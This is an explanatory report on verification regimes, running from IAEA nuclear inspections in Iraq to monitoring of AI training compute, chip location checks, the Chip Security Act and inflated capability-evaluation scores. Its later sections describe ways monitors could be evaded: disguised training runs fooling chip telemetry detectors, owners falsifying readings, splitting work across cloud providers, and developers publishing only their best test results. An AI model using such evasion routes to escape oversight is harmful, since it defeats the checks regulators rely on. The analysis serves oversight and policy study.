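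Before 1991 the IAEA inspected Iraq's Tuwaitha research centre twice a year. Thorne (1992), who led one of the later inspection teams, writes in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* that the buildings the agency checked covered not much more than a quarter of the site. During routine visits, inspectors could go only to agreed points. IAEA Bulletin (1999) concedes that the system "tacitly assumed" that a country had declared all its material.

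The accounts were mostly right about the material they covered. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors quickly located most of the declared material, including fuel that Iraqi staff had moved during the bombing and buried in farmland. But Iraq also had nearly 400 tonnes of unreported uranium and was working on several ways to enrich uranium (raise the share of the light atoms that a bomb needs). Checking the declared stock could reveal theft from it but not the existence of undeclared material.

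### How the hidden programme came out

In April 1991 the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare everything and gave the IAEA wide powers to inspect. Iraq first denied having any material usable in weapons, but nine days later it admitted having some nuclear material and facilities that the IAEA had not known about.

The first inspection team found stripped buildings and burned records at Tuwaitha. After the bombing, someone had wrecked some buildings further and scattered debris from elsewhere to hide the evidence. The team could not work out what the buildings had been for. At a second site, Tarmiya, which Iraq said was a transformer factory, the inspectors noticed equipment for supplying far more electricity than such a factory would need.

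Just after the team left, reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis removing large buried discs from a place near Tuwaitha. The discs were magnets for electromagnetic separation, a method of enriching uranium that the United States had used in the 1940s and then abandoned. American experts who had worked on that programme helped interpret photographs of the buildings at Tarmiya.

A second team went to a military camp where it knew the equipment was, but the Iraqis refused it entry for three days and removed the equipment. When the inspectors learned the new location, they went there without warning. The Iraqis refused them entry again, but two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by the back. Their colleagues chased it and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles, many carrying partly uncovered equipment. Three days had given the Iraqis time to clear the first camp,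 but the delay at the second gate was too short for them to hide the equipment.

Inspectors also wiped dust from surfaces in the damaged buildings, and analysts found uranium with so few light atoms left that only electromagnetic separation could have produced it, according to IAEA Bulletin's *Key Tools for Nuclear Inspections* (2002). In July 1991 Iraq declared its enrichment work. The *Bulletin* credits the samples with helping to prompt the declaration, while Thorne emphasises the convoy, the intelligence and the threat of tougher sanctions, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

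The inspectors also had unusual powers in Iraq, which a former inspector called "dream conditions for verification" in an interview published by PNNL, an American national laboratory. The IAEA lacks such powers in most countries, so it had to find methods that would work under ordinary agreements.

### Four changes to ordinary inspections

The IAEA made environmental sampling part of its routine in 1996. An inspector wipes a surface with a 10-centimetre square of cotton, and laboratories look for uranium and plutonium in the dust. The IAEA's *Swipe Check* puts the detection limit below a trillionth of a gram. It compares a nuclear plant to a kitchen, where some dust remains however often the cook cleans. Someone who wants to remove the evidence has to clean every surface an inspector might wipe.

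Laboratories can dissolve a whole sample and measure its average, or they can examine single particles. Suppose a cloth picks up 1,000 uranium particles of equal size, of which 999 are natural uranium, with 0.7% uranium-235, and one is weapons-grade, with 90%. The average is about 0.8%, which could pass for a slight oddity, but an analyst who measures each particle will find the weapons-grade one. Analysts can also roughly date when plutonium was last purified, because it slowly decays into americium and the ratio between the two changes over time. A plant that supposedly closed ten years ago should not contain freshly purified plutonium.

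The second change was to make more visits random and unannounced. *Field test of short-notice random inspections for inventory-change verification* describes a six-month trial at a Westinghouse fuel plant in the United States in 1993. Every day, before they knew whether inspectors would come, staff recorded the plant's new uranium cylinders and finished fuel assemblies in a computer "mailbox". The items then had to stay available for an agreed time. Inspectors arrived unannounced eight times, mostly straight from Canada, and checked the items against the records.

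If the agreed time were five days, each visit would cover five days of entries, and eight visits would cover about 40 of the 180 days, or 22%. An operator who made one false entry would face a 22% chance of an inspection that could expose it. With false entries on ten widely spaced days, the chance of at least one such inspection would be about 92%. The trial tested whether a working plant could follow the routine. Since nobody was trying to cheat, it did not measure how many cheats the routine would catch.

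The third change was the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that the IAEA's governing board approved in 1997. Countries that adopt it must report on their whole nuclear industry, from mines to waste, including research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit on 24 hours' notice. If they are already at a site, they can ask to see any other building there on two hours' notice, according to the IAEA's glossary of safeguards terms. They can therefore now reach the undeclared part of a site like Tuwaitha. But inspectors are not allowed to systematically verify everything a country reports under the protocol, so they have to choose where to use this access.

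The IAEA also began to judge a country as a whole. Until then, inspectors had followed fixed criteria that set how often and how closely to check each type of facility, whatever else they knew about the country. Under the newer method, described in the IAEA's *The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (2013), analysts list every technically plausible way the country could obtain material for a bomb, then choose checks for each step. For example, a country with only a reactor would have to take used fuel from it and extract the plutonium in a secret plant. Inspectors would therefore count the fuel and also look for signs of extraction, perhaps by taking samples at the country's research institutes.

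Inspections that compare several kinds of evidence are harder to prepare for than inspections on a fixed timetable, because a government hiding nuclear work has to make its imports, research, electricity use and dust samples all fit the same false account. They also give inspectors more discretion, and a government may suspect that this discretion hides political bias. The IAEA says it uses only technical and legal factors and does not rate countries, but outsiders cannot easily check this because the agency keeps much of its information confidential.

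### Where the evidence runs out

The Washington Institute estimates that air and soil sampling can detect trace material from a small enrichment plant at most about 30 km away, depending on the weather. A circle of that radius has an area of about 2,800 square kilometres, so covering Iran would take at least 580 sampling points. The IAEA also needs its board's approval before it can request such wide-area sampling.

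A by-product can show that an activity is happening without showing its purpose. The IAEA has no inspectors in North Korea and monitors the reactor at Yongbyon from a distance. According to Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024* (2024), the agency took the discharge of cooling water as a sign that the reactor was running, and noted four short periods between September 2022 and April 2023 when the discharge stopped. The discharge would be difficult to hide, but it cannot show what North Korea does with the plutonium in the fuel.

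The IAEA's methods also depend on a government letting inspectors in. In June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors were due to visit on the day Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites, and they had to cancel (Liechtenstein, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, Associated Press, 2026). By November 2026 they still had not seen the plant, and Iran had not let them return to any of the bombed sites. The IAEA did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material (*IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant*, The National, 2026).

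Iran's refusal to admit inspectors is an indicator, but a weak one. It would be strong if only countries with something to hide refused. Iran cites the threat of further attacks, and a government that expected bombing might well keep inspectors away whether or not it was building a weapon.

### Checks that fail together

Every kind of evidence has gaps, so authorities combine several. The benefit depends on whether the checks fail for different reasons. Suppose a seller, a bank and a customs office each catch half of all diverters, and that a diverter who fools one has no better chance of fooling the others. Then 50% get past the seller, 25% also get past the bank, and 12.5% get past all three, so together the checks catch 87.5%.

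Now suppose that the seller, the bank and the customs office all read the same end-user certificate. A forgery that fools one will fool the others, so the three checks together catch the same 50% as one.

Most real systems fall between these extremes. If 30% of diverters have a certificate that fools every check, and each check still catches half of all diverters, the three checks together catch about 68%. Adding more offices that trust the certificate cannot raise the figure above 70%.

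*Illicit Trade Networks* (Albright, Burkhard and colleagues, 2020) lists many points at which someone could stop an illegal purchase of weapons-related goods, including the first contact with a supplier, the licence, the customs check and the payment. The number of points is a poor measure of safety if one document is enough to get past most of them. Customs officers in Dubai stopped the Finnish frequency converter on its way to Iran because two documents disagreed.

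A violator can also fool inspectors by showing them the same object twice. Two nuclear plants could pass their audits by lending each other material, so the IAEA sometimes inspects both at the same time. The defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly reused replica servers for a second visit months after the first.

Combining checks also affects honest people. Suppose again that 200 of 10,000 buyers are diverters, and that each check catches half of the diverters and wrongly flags 10% of honest buyers.

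| Rule for flagging a buyer | Diverters flagged (of 200) | Honest buyers flagged (of 9,800) | Chance that a flagged buyer diverts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check only | 100 | 980 | 9% |
| Any of three independent checks | 175 | 2,656 | 6% |
| At least two of the three | 100 | 274 | 27% |
| Any of the three, if each wrongly flags only 1% | 175 | 291 | 38% |

Flagging anyone who fails any one check catches the most diverters but also puts more than a quarter of honest buyers under suspicion. Requiring two failures removes most of those errors, but catches no more diverters than a single check used alone. Reducing false alarms in each check avoids this choice. The IAEA generally accepts only about a 1% chance of a false alarm when it tests a country's material accounts.

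### What strong evidence costs

According to Wagman's *Detecting Nuclear Material Smaller Than a Pin*, the IAEA collected just over 470 environmental samples in 2021. At least two laboratories examine each sample, and dissolving and measuring one takes three to four weeks on average. The work has to be slow because dust can travel and contaminate a sample. Inspectors wipe their own clothes before they begin and work in pairs, with one handling the used cloths and the other the clean equipment. The second laboratory protects an honest country against a mistake by the first, but not against dust from an inspector's sleeve, which both laboratories would find.

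Few authorities can afford to collect such evidence on everyone, so they use cheaper signs to decide where to collect it, as with satellite photographs of tankers. Violators therefore gain by faking the cheaper signs. Authorities can reduce this advantage by making some of the expensive checks at randomly chosen places, but that leaves fewer checks for the most likely suspects.

Strong evidence is also more intrusive. An inspector inside a factory may see trade secrets that a signed statement could leave out. Under the Additional Protocol, a country can ask for "managed access", which lets it shield sensitive equipment as long as inspectors can still answer their question. The IAEA removes the country's name from samples before sending them to outside laboratories. These precautions may not reassure a government that fears its enemies will use the results. In November 2026 Iran complained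 to the IAEA about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and stressed that the agency must keep what it learns confidential.

### Keeping indicators up to date

A sign that is hard to fake today may become easy to fake, so an authority needs to keep measuring how well its checks work. The IAEA, for example, hides test cases among the real ones. Its laboratory near Vienna prepares clean cloths and cloths with a known amount of nuclear material, then sends them out with the inspectors' samples to laboratories that don't know which are which. The IAEA can then measure how often each laboratory finds uranium on a clean cloth or misses it on a prepared one.

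An export agency could test sellers with invented orders, much as the researchers in Chile sent shoppers to ask for illegal fish. If it sent sellers 50 orders that contained a red flag and they questioned 20, the estimated detection rate would be 40%, with a margin of error of about 14 points either way. The test would measure only how well sellers catch the fakes the agency can imagine. If the agency always wrote its test orders in the same style, sellers would learn to recognise them.

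Deciding when to retire a warning sign is harder. In principle, an authority should drop a sign once honest people show it as often as violators do. It can find that out only through random inspections, which catch few violators because violators are rare. Among the invented buyers, 500 random inspections would find about ten diverters. If two of the ten showed the sign, the true share of diverters who show it could be anywhere from 3% to 56%, which is too wide a range to justify a decision. Many agencies will therefore have to pool several years of results, during which the sign may change again.

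An indicator that no longer catches anyone may still be useful. If insurers stopped looking for gaps in ships' tracks, a tanker captain who now goes to the trouble of broadcasting a false position could switch the transmitter off instead. An authority can often do better by checking an old sign occasionally, at random, than by dropping it. Honest firms pay for every sign that stays on the list, so this argument does not justify keeping all of them.

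Court cases also help keep a list current. Albright and colleagues drew on emails and chat records from the prosecution of Cheng, a trader whose network in China supplied Iran's nuclear and missile programmes. They recommend that the US government study such evidence more systematically. The records show how a buyer got past particular checks, which a random inspection may not reveal. But, like the chip cases, they cover only people who were caught.

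A 2026 CSIS proposal would let governments update their warning signs in advance by forecasting a buyer's likely substitutes. Investigators would write a "substitution assessment" covering these substitutes, the redesign each would require, and the purchasing routes the buyer might turn to. The proposal cites the sanctioned Russian company Ostec, whose suppliers sent equipment to a replacement recipient while a company in Kazakhstan made hundreds of shipments to the same network. Such an assessment could have prompted banks and customs officers to look for a successor.

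CSIS also wants governments to judge a control by how it makes an adversary adapt, as well as by how many shipments it stops. If a weapons maker has to redesign a product, wait longer for parts or buy from dealers who sell counterfeits, the control has achieved something even though purchases continue. That is reasonable, but almost any adaptation causes some difficulty, so an agency could call every outcome a success unless it stated beforehand how much delay or extra expense it expected. It could also record which replacement parts it expects weapons makers to use and compare them with the parts investigators later find in captured weapons, to see whether its forecasts are good enough to act on.

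## How well would monitoring of AI computing power hold up?

Training a large AI model is hard to hide because thousands of chips run for weeks or months, drawing megawatts of power and turning nearly all of it into heat. Several governments treat training compute as an early sign that a developer may be building a model with dangerous abilities. Ansari (2026) gives two more reasons for watching it in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey from the University of Chester. Governments can deny people advanced chips more easily than data or algorithms, and they can express compute as a number. A developer can also estimate that number before training begins, when there is no model to test.

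### The thresholds in force

AI laws state thresholds in powers of ten, so 10^25 operations is a 1 followed by 25 zeros.

| Rule | Threshold | What follows above it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | The law presumes a systemic risk, and the developer must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents |
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | 10^26 | The developer must publish a report when it releases the model and tell the state about serious safety incidents; one with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish how it manages catastrophic risks |
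| US Executive Order 14110, revoked in January 2025 | 10^26 | The developer had to report the training run and its security practices to the federal government |

New York has passed a law with the same figure as California's. Regulators rely on the number developers report. Ansari found that the EU, the United States and the UK all lacked an independent technical way to check that number or to detect that a developer had left out a run. Cash reports would have the same weakness if customers counted their own deposits and told the bank the total.

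### How a threshold loses value when nobody cheats

Developers keep getting more capability from each operation, so a fixed threshold can lose value even if everyone obeys it. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate these gains at about sixfold a year. At that rate, a developer needs about a sixth of the compute to reach the same capability after one year, and about 1/36 after two. The table applies this rate to a capability that takes 10^26 operations today, with a threefold rate for comparison.

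| Years from now | Compute needed at sixfold gains | Compute needed at threefold gains |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 3.7 × 10^24 |

The computing power needed for the capability falls below the EU's threshold after about 15 months at the sixfold rate and about 25 months at the threefold rate. For the threshold to keep pace with one capability at the sixfold rate, a regulator would have to lower it by about 14% every month.

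Estimates of this kind start from the training compute of many models. Epoch AI describes combining those figures with a trend in model capabilities, then using statistics to separate gains due to more compute from those due to better software. Companies seldom publish their training compute, so researchers often have to use outside estimates.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the American company Anthropic, disclosed that it had trained most of its 2026 releases, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. He added that public estimates of the training compute for Anthropic's Claude models had typically been too high, and that better algorithms accounted for most of the recent growth in capabilities. If outsiders overestimated the compute of the newest models by more than that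 of older ones, algorithms have improved faster than those estimates imply.

Under California's definition, a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations is not a frontier model, so the duty to publish a report does not apply to it. Anthropic did not have to split a run or misstate a figure to fall outside that duty. Most of the 2026 Claude models are probably still above the EU's lower threshold. But Ansari cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues that the EU raise its threshold to 10^26. Had the EU done so, most of these models would also have been exempt from its duties for systemic risk, unless regulators had designated them individually.

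Erben and colleagues gave this advice because a single threshold cannot serve two regulatory aims for long. The compute that leading developers use for training has doubled about every six months, according to Ansari, so a fixed threshold soon covers models well behind the leaders, just as inflation brought ordinary deposits above the $10,000 cash threshold. A regulator who wants to watch only the strongest models therefore has to raise the threshold, while one who fears a particular capability, such as help with making a weapon, has to lower it.

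Kaplan's disclosure has limits. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the online forum LessWrong, reported that Anthropic confirmed that its figure included the later stages of training. A reply pointed out that "most" leaves room for the strongest Claude models to have used more. The disclosure also covers only models that Anthropic has released. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, notes that Kaplan's charts include three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, and that the last of them scored well above the strongest released model.

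backslashN was worried about international agreements. Some proposals would let researchers publish better algorithms freely, on the assumption that inspectors will be monitoring every cluster of chips large enough to make dangerous use of them. If frontier models need less than 10^26 operations, more clusters are large enough than the proposals assumed.

### Compute that the threshold leaves out

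A training threshold does not cover the compute used to run a finished model, and many models give better answers if they can work on a problem for longer. If a developer trains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations and then uses 10^26 to run it on research problems, the threshold applies to only a third of the 1.5 × 10^26 total.

A developer can also start from an existing model. Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further for a new purpose, usually takes a small fraction of the original compute. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's answers, which gives it part of the larger model's ability. Developers do both for ordinary commercial reasons. California's law counts the compute from the original training together with that from any later fine-tuning, but a developer who fine-tunes someone else's model may not know how much compute the original training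 used. It is less clear how to count a distilled model.

Developers have begun to discuss measures other than computing power. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a set milestone.

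Better algorithms reduce the loss just as extra compute does, so they would not make a limit on loss outdated the way they do a limit on compute. But as Kaplan points out, loss does not depend on the second stage of training, which teaches a model to solve science problems and write code. A company could greatly improve its model at that stage without getting any closer to the limit. Outsiders also cannot measure the loss unless the company lets them use the raw model.

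### What outsiders can still see

Better algorithms make training harder to detect from outside, because a run that needs less compute also needs fewer chips and less power. Assume that an H100 chip achieves 40% of its peak 990 trillion operations a second, draws 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the server, and runs for 100 days.

| Size of the training run | H100 chips needed | Power |
|---|---|---|
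| 10^26 | about 29,000 | 41 megawatts |
| 10^25 | about 2,900 | 4 megawatts |
| 2.8 × 10^24 (the same capability as 10^26, two years later) | about 800 | 1.1 megawatts |

The largest run in the table would need a site four times the size at which BIS advises extra scrutiny. Two years later, a developer could match the result at a site far below that size.

Chip sales are the broadest record of who could carry out a large training run, because only a few companies make advanced AI chips. The record is good for the first sale but gets worse with each resale, as the smuggling cases showed. Ansari also warns that chip manufacturing may not stay this concentrated, which would leave governments with a weaker basis for monitoring.

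Power use is hard to disguise, but it doesn't reliably show whether a facility is training AI. Facilities already meter their electricity, and infrared images can reveal the heat of an undeclared data centre. However, a climate simulation or a financial model can use as much power as training does, and Ansari found no published study that measured how often power readings would wrongly suggest training. Smaller runs hardly stand out. Training BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of only 150 kilowatts.

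Cloud providers, which rent out computing power, have better information. They already record which chips a customer uses, for how many hours, and how the chips are connected, for billing and fraud detection. Ansari rates these records as ready to use. The records do not cover companies that own their chips, and a limit on computing use is weak if each provider counts separately, because a customer can spread work over several providers.

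Providers can also vet their customers, and a full check covers a customer's identity, owners, key staff and stated purpose. Egan and Heim, whom Ansari cites, suggest that providers add up each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fixed fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. On the assumptions above, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 70 million H100-hours, so a warning at half the threshold would come at 35 million. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, that warning level would need to drop to about 1 million after two years.

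The identity check needs no such adjustment, because better algorithms do not change who owns a company. But it has the weaknesses of any paperwork check, and many overseas data centres will have to rely on it under BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access.

Several engineers have proposed putting a meter in the chip. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for its operations and data traffic, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults, not for resisting a dishonest owner. In a design by Petrie, 10,000 small security blocks on each chip would use up an allowance of computation as the chip works. The blocks would take up only about 0.5% of the H100's transistors, so the obstacle is time. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years before enough of the chips are in use. Over the shortest of these timelines, five and a half years, the compute needed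 for a given capability would fall to about 1/420 of its starting level even if algorithms improved only threefold a year.

Ansari argues that chips that can be tampered with may still be good enough for monitoring if tampering leaves a mark, as it does on the seals that nuclear inspectors use. An inspector who finds a broken seal has lost the reading but knows which owner to question.

### Recognising training from a chip's own readings

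A provider or inspector who knows how many chips are running still has to work out what the chips are doing. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (June 2026), Rahman and Tajdari tested whether Nvidia chips' built-in readings are enough to recognise training. They took nine readings once a second, including the chip's power draw, temperature, memory use, and the amount of data moving in and out. The readings do not reveal the customer's data or the model, which makes them easier for customers to accept than an inspection of the code.

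The researchers collected readings from 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip. Of these, 867 trained AI models, 352 ran finished AI models, and 185 did other work, such as scientific simulations, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. The researchers had disguised about half of the training runs. They then taught a program to tell training from everything else and tested it on runs they had not used to teach it.

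The program was right 98.2% of the time. It recognised 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged about 3% of the other work. It was more than 99% accurate on each model of chip after learning only from the other eight, so an inspector might not have to start again when a new chip comes out. It did worse on disguises unlike any it had learned from, recognising fewer than 90% of the runs for five of the 20 kinds of disguise.

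Rahman and Tajdari attribute the success partly to energy use. Training a model on a piece of text takes about three times as much energy as only processing it, because the model must also work backwards to adjust itself, which takes about twice as much computation as the processing. A developer can spread this energy use over time but cannot avoid it.

These results come from short runs on machines with at most eight chips. The runs averaged five minutes each and used about 117 chip-hours in total, whereas frontier training occupies thousands of chips for weeks. The researchers found training harder to hide on several chips than on one, since the chips have to exchange data, but they could not test whether this holds at full scale.

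The false alarms also matter more outside the laboratory. Almost two-thirds of the runs in the study were training, so 97% of the program's flags were correct. If inspectors monitored 10,000 jobs on chips whose owners had promised not to train models, and 100 of the jobs were secret training, the program would flag 99 of those and about 300 permitted jobs. Only one flagged job in four would be a violation. Inspectors could watch a flagged job for longer, but a permitted job that resembles training in the first minute may still resemble it after a week.

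Most rules forbid only large training runs that go unreported, so an inspector would have to combine the program's result with the number of chips and hours to estimate the size of the run. Many flagged jobs would turn out to be lawful training of small models.

How trustworthy the readings are depends on who controls the machine. A cloud provider takes them from its own computers, and a customer controls only the program it runs there. A company that owns its chips also controls the software that reports the readings, and could report false ones. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that such chips would need three protections. The owner must not be able to alter the readings inside the chip, the chip must sign them so that nobody can replace them in transit, and the monitoring software must be able to prove that nobody has replaced it. They present designing this hardware as the next problem, and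 their finding that monitors have the advantage over evaders depends on having such hardware.

An independent power meter would give inspectors some protection in the meantime. The researchers compared a chip's reported power with the reading from a smart plug at the wall for 49 kinds of work on one desktop computer. An inspector could compare a data centre's chip readings with the electricity entering the building, as analysts compare a tanker's reported position with a satellite photograph.

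### Checking where a chip is

Inspectors can't get readings from smuggled chips unless someone finds the chips. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* attributes much of the difficulty of catching smugglers to BIS's very limited resources, which is one reason to ask whether chips could report their own location.

In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviewed Jacob Feldgoise, who worked with Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, to compare ways of tracking chips. They looked at physical inspections, inspections by mail or video, inventory software and several ways of locating chips electronically, including GPS. They assessed whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and only physical inspections and "ping-based" location met all four criteria.

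In a ping-based check, a trusted server sends the chip a signal and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 5 milliseconds is at most about 500 km away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a chip there would take at least 26 milliseconds to reply to a server in Singapore. Network delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never nearer. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes the method as harder to fake than GPS but much less precise.

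The lack of precision matters near a border. Hanoi is about 150 km from China, so a chip that replies to a server in Hanoi within 3 milliseconds could be in southern China. For a chip in Singapore or Dubai, even a rough location is enough to show that it is not in China.

The CSET researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different costs and amounts of smuggling, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings. The simulations rest on the researchers' assumptions about how each method would perform, since nobody has yet used pings for export controls on a large scale. Feldgoise told Tavenner that pings have serious limitations and recommended inspections as a supplement.

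Some of those limitations probably resemble those insurers found with ships' signals. A chip may fail to reply because it is in China, or because someone has switched it off, stored it as a spare or put it on an isolated network. Suppose that 10,000 of a million exported chips have been smuggled into China and never reply, and that 2% of the others are silent for innocent reasons. About 30,000 chips would then be silent, a third of them smuggled. BIS could narrow the search by counting silent chips per buyer, since one customer with 5,000 is more suspicious than 5,000 customers with one each.

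Pings would have made the alleged Super Micro scheme harder to carry out, because a replica server cannot reply to a signal. The buyer could have claimed the real servers were boxed up and switched off, but that excuse would be harder to maintain for thousands of machines over several months.

A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that might serve an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. It also doubts that real-time tracking is feasible at scale. This doubt applies less to pings, which are less demanding because they only check periodically that a chip is not in China. But pings would still not identify users, so cloud providers would have to check their customers.

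### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the original bill required high-performance AI chips to contain security mechanisms before export, and exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. CSIS asked whether such technical controls could replace enforcement by institutions. In the Super Micro case, someone would still have had to act on a warning despite pressure from inside the company.

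The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed its own version in March 2026, under which the Commerce Department would decide which mechanisms count. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the options include facility inspections, company attestations and ping-based signals. Evidence from other kinds of monitoring suggests that these differ greatly in strength.

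| Option | What a smuggler would have to fake | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation by a company | A signed statement | Costs almost nothing to fake |
| Inspection on a known date | A convincing site on that day | The owner has time to prepare |
| Inspection without notice | A convincing site on every day | Expensive, and the host country may refuse |
| Ping-based signal | A reply from the genuine chip, fast enough for the declared place | Silent chips, and places near a border |

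Since one of the options would be enough, the effect of the law would depend largely on the Commerce Department's choice.

In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a blogger who claims no legal experience, notes that the House text provides for "periodic" inspections. The word requires neither fixed intervals nor unannounced visits, and Rehman points out that an owner with notice can move incriminating objects before the auditors arrive. The Chilean fish-market trial and the allegations in the Super Micro case both support this criticism.

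Rehman also objects to the deadlines. The House text gives the Commerce Department a year after enactment to require the first mechanisms, while the 2025 version gave it 180 days. The department has two years from enactment to assess stronger mechanisms and, if it chooses to require them, up to two more years to do so. If the Act became law in December 2026, those stronger mechanisms might not be compulsory until the end of 2030. Avellar's report for IAPS, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, lists methods that the government could introduce much sooner, in about a year.

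The chip industry has opposed the bill. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". "Untested" is fair for large-scale use, but "infeasible" is more doubtful. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could do the tracking, as Newsroom America reported from an interview with *MIT Technology Review*. His account is only moderate evidence, because he supports the bill and Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. The House text also requires only techniques that are feasible when the law takes effect. If pings did not work, the Commerce Department could require inspections.

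Supporters have attached the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported a move in July to add three export-control measures to it. The chair of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, supported them for the first time on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, wrote the next day that Scott's was the last approval needed and that the text of the defence bill could appear within days. Another of the three measures, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. The wording and deadlines above could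 still change until Congress passes the final text.

Under the House version, exporters would have to tell BIS if a mechanism still fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be after a reasonable time for repairs. A missing confirmation would therefore lead to a report, whereas a ship's silence only gave an insurer a reason to ask questions. Chips already smuggled into China would probably remain outside the system, because the requirement applies when someone exports or transfers a chip.

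The text also allows the Commerce Department to keep a record of the location and user of every advanced chip exported, but does not require it to. Rehman would make the record compulsory. Inspectors need a complete list to choose chips at random, and without one they can only visit the buyers they already know about.

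## Do tests of what an AI model can do keep their value once they are known?

A regulator who knows how much compute a developer used still doesn't know what the resulting model can do, and better algorithms make compute a poorer guide every year. Companies and some governments therefore also rely on capability evaluations, which test the model itself. Many AI companies publish safety frameworks, policies in which they name dangerous abilities and promise stronger safeguards once a model has them. Test results are then the warning sign that a model has such an ability. OpenAI runs tests under its own framework and has outside groups run others, as its *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes.

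METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, runs one of the best-known outside tests. The test expresses a model's ability as a time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time.

The developer usually chooses most of the tests, runs them and writes up the results, so it knows the indicators better than smugglers know the red flags used to detect them. It also benefits from high scores on coding tests, which attract customers, but not from high scores on tests for dangerous abilities, which lead to safeguards that cost money and may delay a release.

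### Scores that come out too high

Developers train models on huge amounts of text from the internet, which can include a test's questions and answers. Researchers call this contamination. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues, many of them at the data company Scale AI, measured its effect by writing about 1,200 new school arithmetic problems in the style of a popular public set. Some models' accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new problems, but many of the leading models showed almost no gap. Contamination usually happens by accident, since a developer that collects billions of pages can't easily keep every test out, but it can inflate scores as much as cheating would.

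Developers deliberately train models for the kinds of task that tests contain, which is usually lawful. In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model attempt many tasks and rewards correct answers. This works best when a computer can check the answers, and test designers like such tasks for the same reason. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, which companies had targeted and where answers are easy to check, and warned that other abilities may not have sped up as much. The models really did get better at programming, just as Lazear's pupils learn the topics their teacher announces, and a regulator goes wrong only by assuming that they improved equally at everything else.

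The gap between models' test scores and their performance at real work may be large. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used test scores to estimate the length of task that models can complete 80% of the time, then compared the estimates with figures from OpenAI and Google on work inside those companies. The estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. These ratios are rough because Naam extrapolated the estimates from a general index of test scores. But OpenAI also reported that its models do worse on tasks its employees assign than on METR's original tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

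A developer can also test many versions of a model and publish only the best result. Shivalika Singh and colleagues found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, before it released its Llama 4 models. The ranking's operators disputed parts of the study. Publishing only the best result can inflate a model's score even when every result is genuine. If 27 versions are equally good and luck shifts each score with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will on average be about 20 points too high.

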